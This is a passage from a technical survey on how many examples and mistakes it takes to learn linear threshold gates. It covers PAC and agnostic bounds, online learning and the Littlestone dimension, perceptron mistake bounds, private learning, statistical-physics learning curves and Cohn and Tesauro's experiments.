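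- Training on those blocks alone gives the same hyperplane. It labels the other half of the examples correctly, although it did not depend on them.
- For any choice of blocks made in advance, a hyperplane with error above ε passes such a test with probability at most about e^(−εm/2).
- There are fewer than 4^(n+1) ways to choose n + 1 of the blocks, so the probability that the machine's error exceeds ε is at most about 4^(n+1) · e^(−εm/2).

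Allowing for blocks of unequal size, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2(n + 1) + (2/ε) · ((n + 1) ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

The logarithm of 1/ε disappears because the number of choices of blocks replaces the growth function at 2m and, unlike that function, does not depend on m.

The constants are also small. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 695 examples for nine inputs, 5,923 for 100 and about 57,600 for 1,000. This is smaller than the finite-class bound from eight inputs onwards, whereas the classical VC bound is smaller only from 99. The classical bound's late crossover therefore came mostly from its proof, not from the gate. The guarantees differ in scope, however, because the finite-class bound covers every learner that fits its examples and this one covers only the support vector machine.

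### Noisy labels

If labels contain random errors, or the target is not a threshold function, perhaps no gate fits all the examples. The aim is then a function whose error is within ε of the best gate's error. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give the optimal number of examples for this case, which is of order

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

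The number of examples needed is larger than in the noiseless case by a factor of 1/ε, or 20 when ε = 0.05, because the learner may have to detect a slight bias in an input's labels. If an input has label 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/2, choosing the wrong label adds ε to the error on that input, and finding the more common label takes on the order of 1/ε² examples of it. A source that spreads its probability over n + 1 shattered inputs makes the learner do this for each one. In this setting, choosing the gate with the fewest mistakes on the training set is optimal, with no extra logarithmic factor.

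The finite-class bound slows down in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a function's share of mistakes on the training set can be from its true error. Applying it to every function in the class gives

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ).

For nine inputs this is 34,559 examples, about 40 times the noiseless figure.

Ben-David and colleagues study a case between these two, in which every input has one fixed label but no gate matches all the labels. Seeing the same input again then gives no new information, so the argument about biased coins no longer applies. Their learner finds the gate with the fewest mistakes, but on the training inputs it repeats the labels it has seen instead of using the gate. Let K be the largest number of inputs on which two functions in the class differ. Apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on δ, the learner needs K^(1/3) · d^(2/3)/ε examples,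 and for some classes no learner can improve on this bound.

On the Boolean cube, K is 2^n because the two constant functions differ at every point. The new rate therefore improves on d/ε² only when ε is below roughly (d/2^n)^(1/3). With 100 inputs, that value is about 2^(−31), so for errors of practical size, this bound does not show that fixed labels are easier to learn from than noisy ones.

### How many bits an approximate description takes

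For a linear threshold gate with 100 inputs, 5,923 random examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. The gate can label these examples in only about 2^728 ways, so the labels provide at most about 728 bits of information, less than 8% of the cardinal capacity.

An approximation with 5% error leaves most of the function undetermined. To measure how much information such an approximation needs, we choose as many threshold functions as possible such that any two disagree with probability more than ε on an input from the source, and call their number M. Every other threshold function is within ε of one on this list, since otherwise we could add it. Naming the nearest function on the list therefore describes any threshold function to accuracy ε and takes log₂ M bits.

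A short argument shows that M is small. Draw k random inputs. Two functions on the list agree on all of them with probability at most e^(−εk). If k is (2/ε) ln M, the expected number of pairs that agree on all k inputs is less than 1, so some set of k inputs distinguishes every function on the list. The M functions then produce M different dichotomies of k inputs, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma

M ≤ (ek/d)^d, with k = (2/ε) ln M.

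With 100 inputs and ε = 0.05, this limits log₂ M to about 958 bits for every source.

David Haussler's packing bound, from *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991), removes an unnecessary logarithm from this estimate. Suppose a class has VC dimension d on N inputs, and any two functions on the list differ on at least k of them. Then the list has at most (cN/(k + d))^d members, where c is a constant. If k is εN, the length of the description is at most

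d log₂(c/ε) bits.

Repeating inputs in proportion to their probability extends the bound to sources that favour some inputs. The small weights that De and colleagues found give a description of order n bits for fixed ε when all inputs are equally likely. Haussler's bound gives the same order for every source.

Each halving of ε adds about n + 1 bits to this limit. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, two different threshold functions disagree with probability at least 2^(−n), so an exact description needs ε to be about that small. Reaching that ε from a constant error takes about n halvings, which add about n² bits in total. The cardinal capacity includes the bits from all these halvings, while learning to a fixed accuracy requires only those from the first few.

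*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) reaches a similar figure by measuring how much a learned function's mistakes reveal about its training set. In its setup, m pairs of examples are drawn, and a coin toss for each pair decides which member to train on. Someone who knows all 2m examples and sees which ones the learned function gets wrong may be able to infer something about the tosses. The tosses contain m bits, but the mistakes of a randomised majority vote of five functions reveal only on the order of d bits about them, whatever the source of the examples. Together with a bound on the vote's training error, this again gives the optimal rate of learning.

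Random examples supply the remaining bits very slowly. Suppose the target is the AND of 100 inputs and all input vectors are equally likely. The constant 0 agrees with the target on every input except the all-ones vector, so a learner must see that vector to distinguish them, which takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ examples on average.

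## Learning from adversarial examples and learning privately

The number of random examples needed to learn a gate grows like n, but only if they all come from the same distribution. Online learning doesn't assume this. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before finding out the correct one. An adversary may choose each input after seeing the learner's earlier predictions, as long as some threshold function fits all the labels it gives. For a linear threshold gate, the smallest bound on mistakes that any learner can guarantee grows like n², as the cardinal capacity does.

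### The halving algorithm

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes the halving algorithm, a simple online learner for any finite class. The algorithm keeps a list of all the functions in the class that agree with every label so far. For each new input, it predicts the label that most of these functions give.

When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the functions on the list gave the wrong label, and the algorithm removes them. The target always stays on the list. A list of T_n functions can be halved at most log₂ T_n times before only the target is left, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ T_n mistakes on any sequence of examples, however long. The limit is 57 mistakes for gates with nine inputs and 9,476 for gates with 100.

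With two inputs, the list starts with 14 functions. Suppose the target function outputs 1 only on 00, and the algorithm predicts 0 in a tie.

| Input | Functions giving 1 | Functions giving 0 | Prediction | Correct label | Functions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 01 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm makes three mistakes, the maximum possible under the bound of log₂ 14 ≈ 3.81. No learner can guarantee fewer, because the gate shatters the first three inputs. An adversary can present these inputs one at a time and declare every prediction wrong, and some threshold function will still fit the labels.

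### The Littlestone dimension

For larger gates, an adversary can force many more than n + 1 mistakes by choosing each input in response to the labels it has already given. The adversary's plan is a binary tree with an input at each branching point and one branch for each label. The tree is usable if, for every path from top to bottom, some function in the class fits all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest usable tree in which all paths have the same length. A shattered set gives a usable tree as deep as the set is large, with the same input at every branching point on a level, so the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension.

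An adversary with a tree of depth k forces k mistakes by always taking the branch that contradicts the prediction. Littlestone also proved that when k is the Littlestone dimension, some learner never makes more than k mistakes. For each input, this learner splits the functions consistent with the labels so far by the label they give the input, and predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the functions have dimension d before the split, the two parts can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new input would give a tree of depth d + 1. A mistake leaves only the part that the learner didn't choose, so it lowers the dimension by at least 1.

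An adaptive adversary can force many mistakes even on half-intervals, whose VC dimension is only 1. The adversary presents a point in the middle of the range where the label could still change from 1 to 0 and declares the prediction wrong, which leaves about half of the possible places for the change. Repeating this binary search forces ⌊log₂ c⌋ mistakes if there are c possible places at the start. Daga and Ramu (2026) confirm in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* that this number is exact.

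### Binary search on successive thresholds

Maass and Turán report a lower bound of order n² on the number of mistakes made in learning the gate. The construction behind the recursive lower bound on T_n gives a short proof of this bound.

- The adversary first presents only inputs with xₙ = 0 and forces as many mistakes as it can. Some threshold function g of n − 1 inputs fits all the labels so far.
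- It then fixes weights for g that give all 2^(n−1) vectors different weighted sums. The second threshold, θ − wₙ, can still be anywhere because no label has depended on wₙ.
- The inputs with xₙ = 1, in order of their weighted sums, therefore form a row with 2^(n−1) + 1 possible places for the second threshold. Binary search forces n − 1 more mistakes for n ≥ 2.

A gate with one input can label both of its input vectors freely, which allows two mistakes. Adding the later stages gives at least

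2 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 + 2

mistakes. With 100 inputs this is 4,952, about 49 times the VC dimension. The halving algorithm makes at most 9,476, so its guarantee is within a factor of two of the best possible. This is not true of every class. Maass and Turán constructed one for which two mistakes are enough but the halving algorithm can make a number that grows with the logarithm of the size of the class.

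A fixed source cannot reproduce the adversary's strategy of presenting only inputs whose labels are still in doubt. After a few steps of binary search, these inputs make up a small part of the row, so a source that spreads its probability over the whole row rarely produces them.

Letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses does not change the order of growth. Daga and Ramu cite Auer and Long's result that such queries reduce the optimal total of mistakes and queries by a factor of at most about 2.41. The total has to include queries because otherwise a learner could ask about the whole cube and make no mistakes.

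### Efficient learners and the perceptron rule

The halving algorithm is impractical for large gates because its list starts with nearly 2^(n²) functions. A more practical version measures volume in weight space instead of counting functions. It starts with a cube of weight settings large enough to include integer weights for every threshold function, and predicts the label given by more than half of the remaining volume. Each mistake removes at least half of that volume. The remaining settings form a convex set, so random sampling can estimate the volumes efficiently.

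The number of mistakes depends on how small the target's region can be. The bound on integer weights implies that every region contains a cube occupying at least about 2^(−(n²/2) log₂ n) of the starting volume. The learner therefore makes at most on the order of n² log n mistakes, or about 24,500 for 100 inputs. The extra factor of log n comes from the narrowest regions.

Rosenblatt's perceptron rule is much simpler. *Perceptron, Winnow, and PAC Learning* (Servedio, 2002) analyses a version that starts with all weights and the threshold at 0 and changes them only after a mistake. If the gate wrongly outputs 0, the rule adds the input vector to the weights and lowers the threshold by 1. If the gate wrongly outputs 1, it subtracts the input vector and raises the threshold by 1.

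The perceptron convergence theorem limits the number of mistakes, M. Let U be the length of the target's setting, including its threshold, and suppose that the target's weighted sum is at least ξ away from its threshold on every input. Each mistake increases the inner product of the learner's setting with the target's by at least ξ. It increases the squared length of the learner's setting by at most n + 1, because the wrong prediction means that the change points partly against the current setting. So Mξ/U is at most √(M(n + 1)), which gives

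M ≤ (n + 1)U²/ξ².

For majority, this is of order n³. But some functions need very large weights, and the rule changes each weight by at most 1 per mistake. An adversary can keep presenting inputs that the gate gets wrong until the gate computes the target exactly. For Håstad's function of 1,024 inputs, the rule then makes at least 2^3752 mistakes, whereas the halving algorithm makes at most about 2^20.

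The perceptron rule can also make very many mistakes on much simpler targets. Servedio considers functions built by adding one input at a time, alternating OR with AND, as in ((x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃) OR x₄. Their weights must grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. With 101 inputs, the largest weight is at least 1.35 × 10²⁰, so the rule can make at least that many mistakes, although 102 well-chosen examples are enough to identify the function.

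The difficult inputs are those close to the separating hyperplane. Few inputs lie there for these functions, and Servedio proved that the rule learns the functions efficiently when all inputs are equally likely. Littlestone's Winnow algorithm multiplies weights instead of adding to them. When the target is an OR, its mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs, but Servedio gives explicit threshold functions and sequences of examples on which it still makes exponentially many mistakes.

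### Pure differential privacy

A learning algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy if replacing any one training example changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^α, for a fixed α. Anyone who sees the learned function can therefore infer little about any single example, such as one patient's record.

Feldman and Xiao (2014), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, proved that, for fixed α, error and probability of failure, α-differentially private learning requires at least on the order of the Littlestone dimension in random examples. For the linear threshold gate, this is at least on the order of n² examples, compared with n without privacy.

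The proof relates private learning to sending a message. Alice has a function f, Bob has an input x, and they share random coin tosses. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then work out f(x) with probability at least 2/3.

A private learner that needs m examples gives Alice and Bob a way to do this. If they run it on m meaningless examples, replacing these one by one with real examples of f would change the probability of a good output by a factor of at most e^(αm). So a good output must appear about once in every e^(αm) runs on the meaningless examples. Alice and Bob use the shared coin tosses to generate the same long list of outputs, and Alice sends the position of a good one, which takes on the order of αm bits.

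A mistake tree gives a lower bound on the length of the message. Alice can encode any k bits as a path down a tree of depth k and choose a function f that fits the path. If Bob knows the first i − 1 bits, he knows which input comes next on the path, and the value of f there is the ith bit. Feldman and Xiao use the known result that Bob needs a message of order k bits to be able to recover any bit in this way, so m must be at least of order k.

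This lower bound is optimal for the gate up to a constant factor. The exponential mechanism, a standard private algorithm, picks each threshold function with probability proportional to e^(αs/2), where s is the number of training examples that the function labels correctly. Replacing one example changes each s by at most 1, which keeps the algorithm private. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function mislabels at most (2/α)(ln T_n + ln(1/δ)) training examples. With 100 inputs, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 263,000 examples are enough to keep this bound below 5% of the training set.

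For private learning from an unknown source, the cardinal capacity therefore gives the right order of growth. If the learner knows the source in advance, the extra factor of n disappears. The learner can then apply the exponential mechanism to a list of approximations for that source, which it could not prepare otherwise. By Haussler's packing bound, indexing this list takes only order n bits for a fixed error.

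### Approximate differential privacy

Approximate differential privacy also allows each probability to exceed the limit by a small amount β. Learning can then require far fewer examples. For half-intervals on 2^b points, pure privacy requires on the order of b examples, while approximate privacy requires only about log* b, the number of times one must take the logarithm of b to reach 1. Even for b = 2^65536, log* b is 5.

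More generally, *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves that privately learning a class of Littlestone dimension L requires at least on the order of log* L examples. *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1* (2025) gives a learner that nearly matches this bound for every class of VC dimension 1. Several researchers then conjectured that, for every class, a number of examples polynomial in the VC dimension and log* L is enough.

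Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026), in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning*, disproved this with classes of VC dimension 2 that need on the order of L log L examples to learn privately. A small VC dimension therefore does not guarantee that a private learner needs few examples. In their construction, the examples come from a hidden sequence of L − 2 nested sets, and an accurate predictor can be used to find a member of the largest set. Without privacy, a single example is enough to do this, because each example identifies a set in the sequence. A private learner cannot rely on a few examples from any one set, so it needs on the order of log L from each.

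*Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) proves that order L log L examples are always enough, and these classes also show that this general upper bound in terms of L is tight. For the gate, it gives order n² log n examples, slightly more than the exponential mechanism needs, and that mechanism satisfies the stricter pure definition of privacy.

*Private Component-by-Component Learning* (Karni and Tsfadia, 2026) improves the bounds for gates whose inputs can take many values. Its learner chooses the weights one at a time. After each choice, it relabels the next batch of examples so that some gate with the chosen weights fits them all. If each input can take one of k values, the learner uses on the order of n^2.5 · log* k examples, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound with the same dependence on k grew like n^5.5. The lower bound is of order n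 + log* k, or n log* k if the learner must output a gate.

For binary inputs, the n^2.5 bound is worse than the n² that the exponential mechanism achieves. These bounds leave open whether learning with approximate privacy on the Boolean cube requires order n examples, order n² or something in between.

### Valiant's original model

Valiant's 1984 paper defined a stricter form of learning than the PAC model that later grew out of it. The learner receives random examples with label 1 only, and may query the label of any input. With probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis must never output 1 where the target outputs 0, and must output 0 on at most a fraction ε of positive examples, weighted by the distribution they are drawn from. The number of examples and label queries may grow only polynomially in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

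Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) proved in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that threshold functions on the Boolean cube are not learnable in this model, because a threshold gate can separate any single corner of the cube from the others.

Suppose the target is the constant 1 and all corners are equally likely. Any corner that the learner has neither seen nor asked about could be the only one with label 0, and the data would look the same. To avoid a false 1, the learner must usually output 0 there, so it can output 1 on little more than the corners it has already checked. For ε = δ = 0.05, it must see or ask about at least 85% of the cube. The number of examples and queries needed is therefore of order 2^n, and neither the VC dimension nor the cardinal capacity determines it. The halving algorithm avoids this requirement because it may guess 1 on unseen corners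 and risk a mistake.

If the inputs can be any real vectors, threshold functions become learnable. With two inputs, the learner takes the convex hull of its positive examples and looks for a triangle that contains the hull and lies entirely on the target's positive side. Such a triangle always exists. If we slide a line parallel to the target's boundary toward the hull, it first touches the hull at a corner, and extending the hull's two edges from that corner gives two sides of the triangle. This corner is unknown, but the learner can test each candidate triangle by querying the labels of its three corners. If all three are positive, so is the whole triangle, because the positive side is convex.

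In n dimensions, Hanneke and colleagues replace the triangle with a simplex, which has n + 1 corners. For fixed ε and δ, their learner needs on the order of n² log n examples and n³ log³ n questions. The method does not work on the Boolean cube because the learner cannot ask about the simplex's corners, which are generally not binary vectors.

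## Typical learning curves in calculation and experiment

A learning guarantee must cover the worst source and the worst target, so it may greatly overestimate the number of examples a gate usually needs. In 1989 Gardner and Derrida studied an average case instead. In their model, a teacher gate with random weights labels m random inputs, and a student gate learns from these examples. The learning curve is the student's average generalisation error as a function of m.

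As in Gardner's work on storage, inputs and labels are 1 or −1, the threshold is 0, and weight vectors lie on a sphere. The student sees m = αn examples, or α per weight, and n tends to infinity while α stays fixed. Because the threshold is not adjustable, the VC dimension is n instead of n + 1.

### Error and angle

The generalisation error depends only on the angle θ between the two weight vectors. Both weighted sums depend only on the input's projection onto the plane that contains these vectors. If the source favours no direction, the projection points in every direction of the plane equally often. The teacher's output changes at the line perpendicular to its weight vector, and the student's output at the line perpendicular to the student's. The two lines cross at angle θ, and the gates disagree in the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up an angle of 2θ out of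 2π, so

generalisation error = θ/π.

If the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors is θ, the student errs with probability θ/π. It is wrong half the time at a right angle, and an error of 1% requires an angle of 1.8 degrees. The cosine of θ is the overlap R between the two vectors. The formula is approximate for random inputs of 1 and −1, but it becomes exact for typical weight vectors as n grows.

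### A random student and the best student

The simplest student picks a random weight vector from all those that fit the examples. Physicists call this Gibbs learning. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* estimates its error by counting the students that survive the examples. For large n, the share of the sphere at angle θ from the teacher is roughly (sin θ)^n. A student with error ε fits all m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The average volume of surviving students with error ε is therefore about

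exp(n[ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε)]).

The first term favours large errors, because most of the sphere is far from the teacher, and the second favours small ones. For large α the two terms balance at ε ≈ 1/α.

This estimate is too high because a few unusual training sets inflate the average volume, as they did in the storage problem. The replica method corrects for them. Györgyi and Tishby applied it to this student in 1990, and *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) gives the result for large α as 0.625/α.

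The best possible student, called Bayes-optimal, predicts the label that the larger part of the surviving volume gives. Its error for large α is 0.442/α, smaller by a factor of √2. Opper and Haussler (1991), in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm*, derived this factor, which has a short explanation:

- The examples do not distinguish the teacher from any other survivor. Two random survivors therefore have the same overlap R with each other as each has with the teacher.
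- For large n, the vote of all survivors gives the same outputs as one gate whose weight vector is their average. Averaging many vectors of length 1 with overlap R gives a vector of length √R, so its overlap with the teacher, after normalisation, is R/√R = √R.
- For a small angle θ, R is about 1 − θ²/2 and √R about 1 − θ²/4. Averaging therefore halves the squared angle.

The following errors come from solving the replica equation for R.

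| Examples per weight, α | Random consistent student | Bayes-optimal student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| large | 0.625/α | 0.442/α |

The support vector machine's error falls in between, at 0.5005/α. With 100 inputs, it typically needs about 1,000 examples to reach an error of 5%, about half the 2,019 examples that guarantee this average error for every source.

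With a random teacher, the error still falls as n/m, and only the constant is better than in the worst case. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues proved in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* that, for any class of VC dimension d and any source, the average error is at most d/m for the Bayes-optimal student and 2d/m for the random student, if the student knows the distribution from which the target comes. For the typical gate, the errors are smaller than these bounds by factors of about 2.3 and 3.2, respectively.

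Buhot and colleagues tested the theory in simulations with binary inputs and between 1 and 14 examples per weight. They trained the Bayes-optimal student by gradient descent on 500 to 20,000 training sets for each combination of n and α. The average error was slightly below the theoretical value, but the gap shrank in proportion to 1/n. The variation between training sets also disappeared in the limit of large n, which supports the assumption that one typical curve describes nearly all of them.

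### Cardinal capacity and the total number of mistakes

The learning curve falls as n/m, in line with the VC dimension, but the cardinal capacity limits the area under it. Suppose a fraction p of the surviving volume gives the next input label 1. The random student and the teacher are both drawn at random from this volume, so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The correct label supplies H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than H(p)/2, the expected number of mistakes is at most half the expected number of bits supplied. Haussler and colleagues use this inequality to connect learning curves with the number of dichotomies.

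On the Boolean cube, the labels can supply at most log₂ T_n bits in total. A student with 100 inputs that chooses a new random survivor before each prediction therefore makes at most 4,738 mistakes on average, however many examples it sees. If the error followed the typical curve, 0.625n/m, until m reached 2^n, the total would be about 0.43n² mistakes, just under the limit of n²/2. Nearly all of them would occur at enormous values of m, where the error is already tiny.

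### The jump to perfect generalisation

If every weight is 1 or −1, the error drops suddenly to zero when α is about 1.249 (older papers often give 1.245). In *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found such a transition for discrete weights, but their theory for continuous weights gives an error that falls as 1/m.

Counting students according to their error explains most of this. About 2^(nH(x)) students differ from the teacher in a fraction x of their weights. Their overlap with it is 1 − 2x, so their error is ε(x) = arccos(1 − 2x)/π, and the expected number that fit all the examples is about

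2^(n[H(x) + α log₂(1 − ε(x))]).

For small x, the error is about (2/π)√x, while H(x) shrinks almost as fast as x, so there are too few students close to the teacher for any to survive. But with continuous weights, there are always many students even closer to the teacher.

The exponent is largest near x = 0.15 and becomes negative for every x once α passes 1.448. The expected number of wrong survivors then tends to zero, so only the teacher remains. The true transition comes earlier because rare training sets inflate this average too. The transition cannot come before α = 1, since the teacher has n bits and each label gives at most one bit.

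*The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* gives an early proof that αn examples identify the teacher with probability close to 1 when α = 2.0821. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved that the replica formulas are correct and evaluated them numerically, placing the transition at α = 1.249. According to the replica equations, a random student consistent with the examples still mislabels about a quarter of new inputs just below this transition.

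Finding the teacher in practice takes more examples than are needed to determine it in principle. Barbier and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. It reaches perfect generalisation only above α = 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493 the examples determine the teacher, but they knew of no efficient algorithm that does better and tended to think none exists. They also studied teachers in which some weights are zero and the rest follow a normal distribution. For these teachers, the learning curve was smooth, with no jump, and message passing was optimal throughout.

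Neither measure of capacity predicts the jump. For weights of 1 and −1, the cardinal capacity is n bits when n is odd, and the VC dimension is at most n. With 1,000 inputs, the finite-class bound requires about 14,100 examples to guarantee 5% error, although about 1,250 typically leave no error. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues trace such differences to a step in the bound's proof that treats every function with error above ε as if its error were exactly ε. Most of these functions have a much larger error and are ruled out sooner. Grouping functions into shells of equal error, as in the count above, gives tighter bounds, but this requires knowing the source.

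### Cohn and Tesauro's experiments

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, measured learning curves for fixed targets instead of random ones. Two of their four tasks need only a single gate:

- **Majority:** the output is 1 if more than half of 50 binary inputs are 1.
- **Real-valued threshold:** the output is 1 if 50 inputs between 0 and 1 add up to more than 25.

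The other two tasks have 26 inputs, the last of which is binary. The output is 1 when the last input disagrees with the majority function of the other 25 in one task, and with their real-valued threshold function in the other. No single gate can compute these functions, so Cohn and Tesauro used networks with three hidden units.

They trained the networks by back-propagation with momentum, a form of gradient descent, on inputs drawn uniformly. Training stopped when the network's output for every example was within a set margin of the correct value, and they discarded runs that had not finished after 50,000 passes through the data. They then tested each network on 2,048 new inputs. For the single gates, training sets ranged from 40 to 500 examples in steps of 20, with 20 networks for each size. They discarded 3.8% of the majority runs and 7.7% of the real-valued ones.

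To find the shape of each curve, they fitted both an exponential, Ae^(−m/m₀), and a 1/m law, B/(m + a). They also added realistic noise to each fitted curve many times, to see how closely data generated from that curve would fit it.

For majority, the error fell exponentially. The exponential fit had a squared correlation of 0.982, higher than for 40% of its artificial data sets, while the 1/m fit did better than only 6% of its own. For the real-valued task, the 1/m law fit better. Its squared correlation was 0.996, higher than for 40% of its artificial data sets, while the exponential had 0.943, higher than for 14% of its own.

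The networks with hidden units showed the same difference, but less clearly. Training sets had up to 1,000 examples, with 40 runs for each size. The fits used only sizes of 200 or more because the curves changed shape there. The real-valued version fitted a 1/m law better than an exponential (0.997 against 0.959). The binary version fitted an exponential better (0.994 against 0.940), but the test with artificial data was inconclusive, and part of the curve seemed to fall more slowly than an exponential.

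Changes to the learning rate, momentum, initial weights and stopping rule made no significant difference to generalisation. Changing the frequency of weight updates altered the constants but not the shape of the curve. All four curves lay below the VC bounds. The real-valued ones were within a small constant factor of a bound by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, although that bound may not apply to back-propagation.

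### Why majority was easier

Some theories of the time predicted exponential learning if there is a gap in the possible errors, so that no function in the class is almost correct. The gate with weights of 1 and −1 has such a gap, because changing even one weight changes a fraction of about 0.64/√n of the outputs. Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, found no evidence of a gap in the cases where they observed exponential learning.

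Majority has no such gap when the gate's weights are unrestricted. Changing the label of any one input vector with 25 or 26 ones gives another threshold function, so about 248 trillion threshold functions differ from majority on a single input vector. Each has an error of 2^(−50).

The spacing of the inputs probably matters more. With binary inputs the number of ones is a whole number, so it is always at least half a unit (0.14 standard deviations) from a cut-off of 25.5. A student whose weights are nearly right misclassifies few inputs, because few are close enough to the boundary for a small error in the weights to matter. Real-valued inputs can be arbitrarily close to the boundary. The experiments also could not rule out that back-propagation favours some of the gates that fit the examples over others.

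The measurements cover only 0.8 to 10 examples per weight, so they don't establish how the curves behave for much larger m.

### Exponential curves below a 1/m bound

An exponential learning curve is consistent with the VC bound, which is an upper limit. It is also consistent with the matching lower bound, which guarantees only that for each number of examples m, some source makes learning slow. That source may differ from one m to another.

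To see the difference, suppose each single-1 vector in that argument's hard case has a fixed probability p instead of 1/m. Any learner's average error is then at least about (np/2)(1 − p)^m, which falls exponentially with m. The table gives this error for 50 inputs.

| Examples, m | p = 0.01 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.0005 | Highest for any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.012 | 0.092 |
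| 500 | 0.0016 | 0.018 | 0.0097 | 0.018 |
| 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0009 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |

Each source gives an exponential learning curve, but the highest error across sources at each m is about n/(2em), which falls only as 1/m. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet and colleagues, 2020) also describes PAC bounds as limits on the upper envelope of all learning curves. It proves that if the source stays fixed as m grows, the best guaranteed rate for any class is either exponential, 1/m, or arbitrarily slow.

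On the Boolean cube, the learning curve of every learner that fits its examples eventually falls exponentially for a fixed source and target, because there are finitely many wrong functions and the probability that each one fits m examples shrinks exponentially with m. But some of these functions may have an error of only 2^(−n), so the exponential stage may not begin until m is comparable with the size of the cube. This argument therefore cannot explain what Cohn and Tesauro saw with 500 examples.

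### Measuring the VC dimension

Another kind of experiment estimates the VC dimension itself from data. Vapnik, Levin and LeCun (1994) did this for several types of linear classifier in *Measuring the VC-Dimension of a Learning Machine*. Their method takes two labelled sets of m inputs and looks for the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on them.

Ordinary training can search for this difference. If we reverse the labels in the first set and train on both sets together, the classifier with the fewest mistakes is the one whose error rate on the original first set most exceeds its error rate on the second. When m is small, a gate can get the first set entirely wrong and the second entirely right, so the difference is 1. As m grows, the difference shrinks towards 0. Vapnik and colleagues derived a theoretical curve for this decline and fitted it to the measurements to estimate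 the capacity.

Linear classifiers are a good test of the estimation method because their VC dimension is known to be n + 1. *Estimated VC dimension for risk bounds* (2011) reports that the method estimated it accurately in simulations. The paper also notes that the estimates fluctuate, so using one directly in a VC bound does not give a valid guarantee. It proves that the estimate is close to the true value with high probability, which lets a bound account for the uncertainty.

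The measured dimension can also depend on the source and the training method. If 40 of a gate's 50 inputs are always 0, the gate behaves like one with ten inputs, and its measured dimension should be about 11 instead of 51. Training that fails to find the gate with the fewest mistakes lowers the estimate further. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* shows that penalising large weights (weight decay), pruning weights and compressing the inputs also reduce the effective dimension of a linear classifier. An effective dimension of 11 may describe learning from the original source well, but it gives no guarantee for a new source that uses the other 40 inputs.

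## Why counting functions equally can mislead

Cardinal capacity counts every threshold function once, no matter how much of weight space produces it. If we choose the weights at random, functions produced by a large part of weight space come up far more often than those produced by a small part. A learner may need far fewer examples than the count of functions suggests if it can use these differences in probability, or if the inputs stay away from the separating hyperplane.

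### The number of 1s is uniform

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied a gate with n inputs and no adjustable threshold. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum is above 0, so the all-zero input always gets 0. The weights come from a continuous distribution that stays the same when any weight changes sign, such as independent normal distributions with mean 0. They proved that the number of input vectors the gate labels 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1.

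To prove this, fix the sizes a₁, …, aₙ of the weights and leave only their signs to chance.

- Let s be the sum of the sizes of the positive weights. For an input vector x, let y be the vector we get by flipping the bits of x that have positive weights. The weighted sum of x is then s − (a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ).
- The gate therefore outputs 1 on x exactly when a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ is less than s. As x runs through the whole cube, so does y, so t is the number of subsets of the sizes whose total is less than s.
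- The positive weights are themselves one of the 2^n subsets. With probability 1 all the subset totals are different, so each choice of signs gives a different t, and every value from 0 to 2^n − 1 occurs once. All choices of signs are equally likely, so all values of t are too.

For example, the sizes 4, 2 and 1 have subset totals from 0 to 7. With weights 4, −2 and 1, s is 5. Five of the totals are less than s, so the gate outputs 1 on five inputs: 100, 110, 101, 111 and 001.

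Few functions have a very small or very large t, so each of them gets a large share of the probability. A three-input gate without a threshold can compute 32 functions. If the weights are independent and have the same distribution, the probabilities are as follows.

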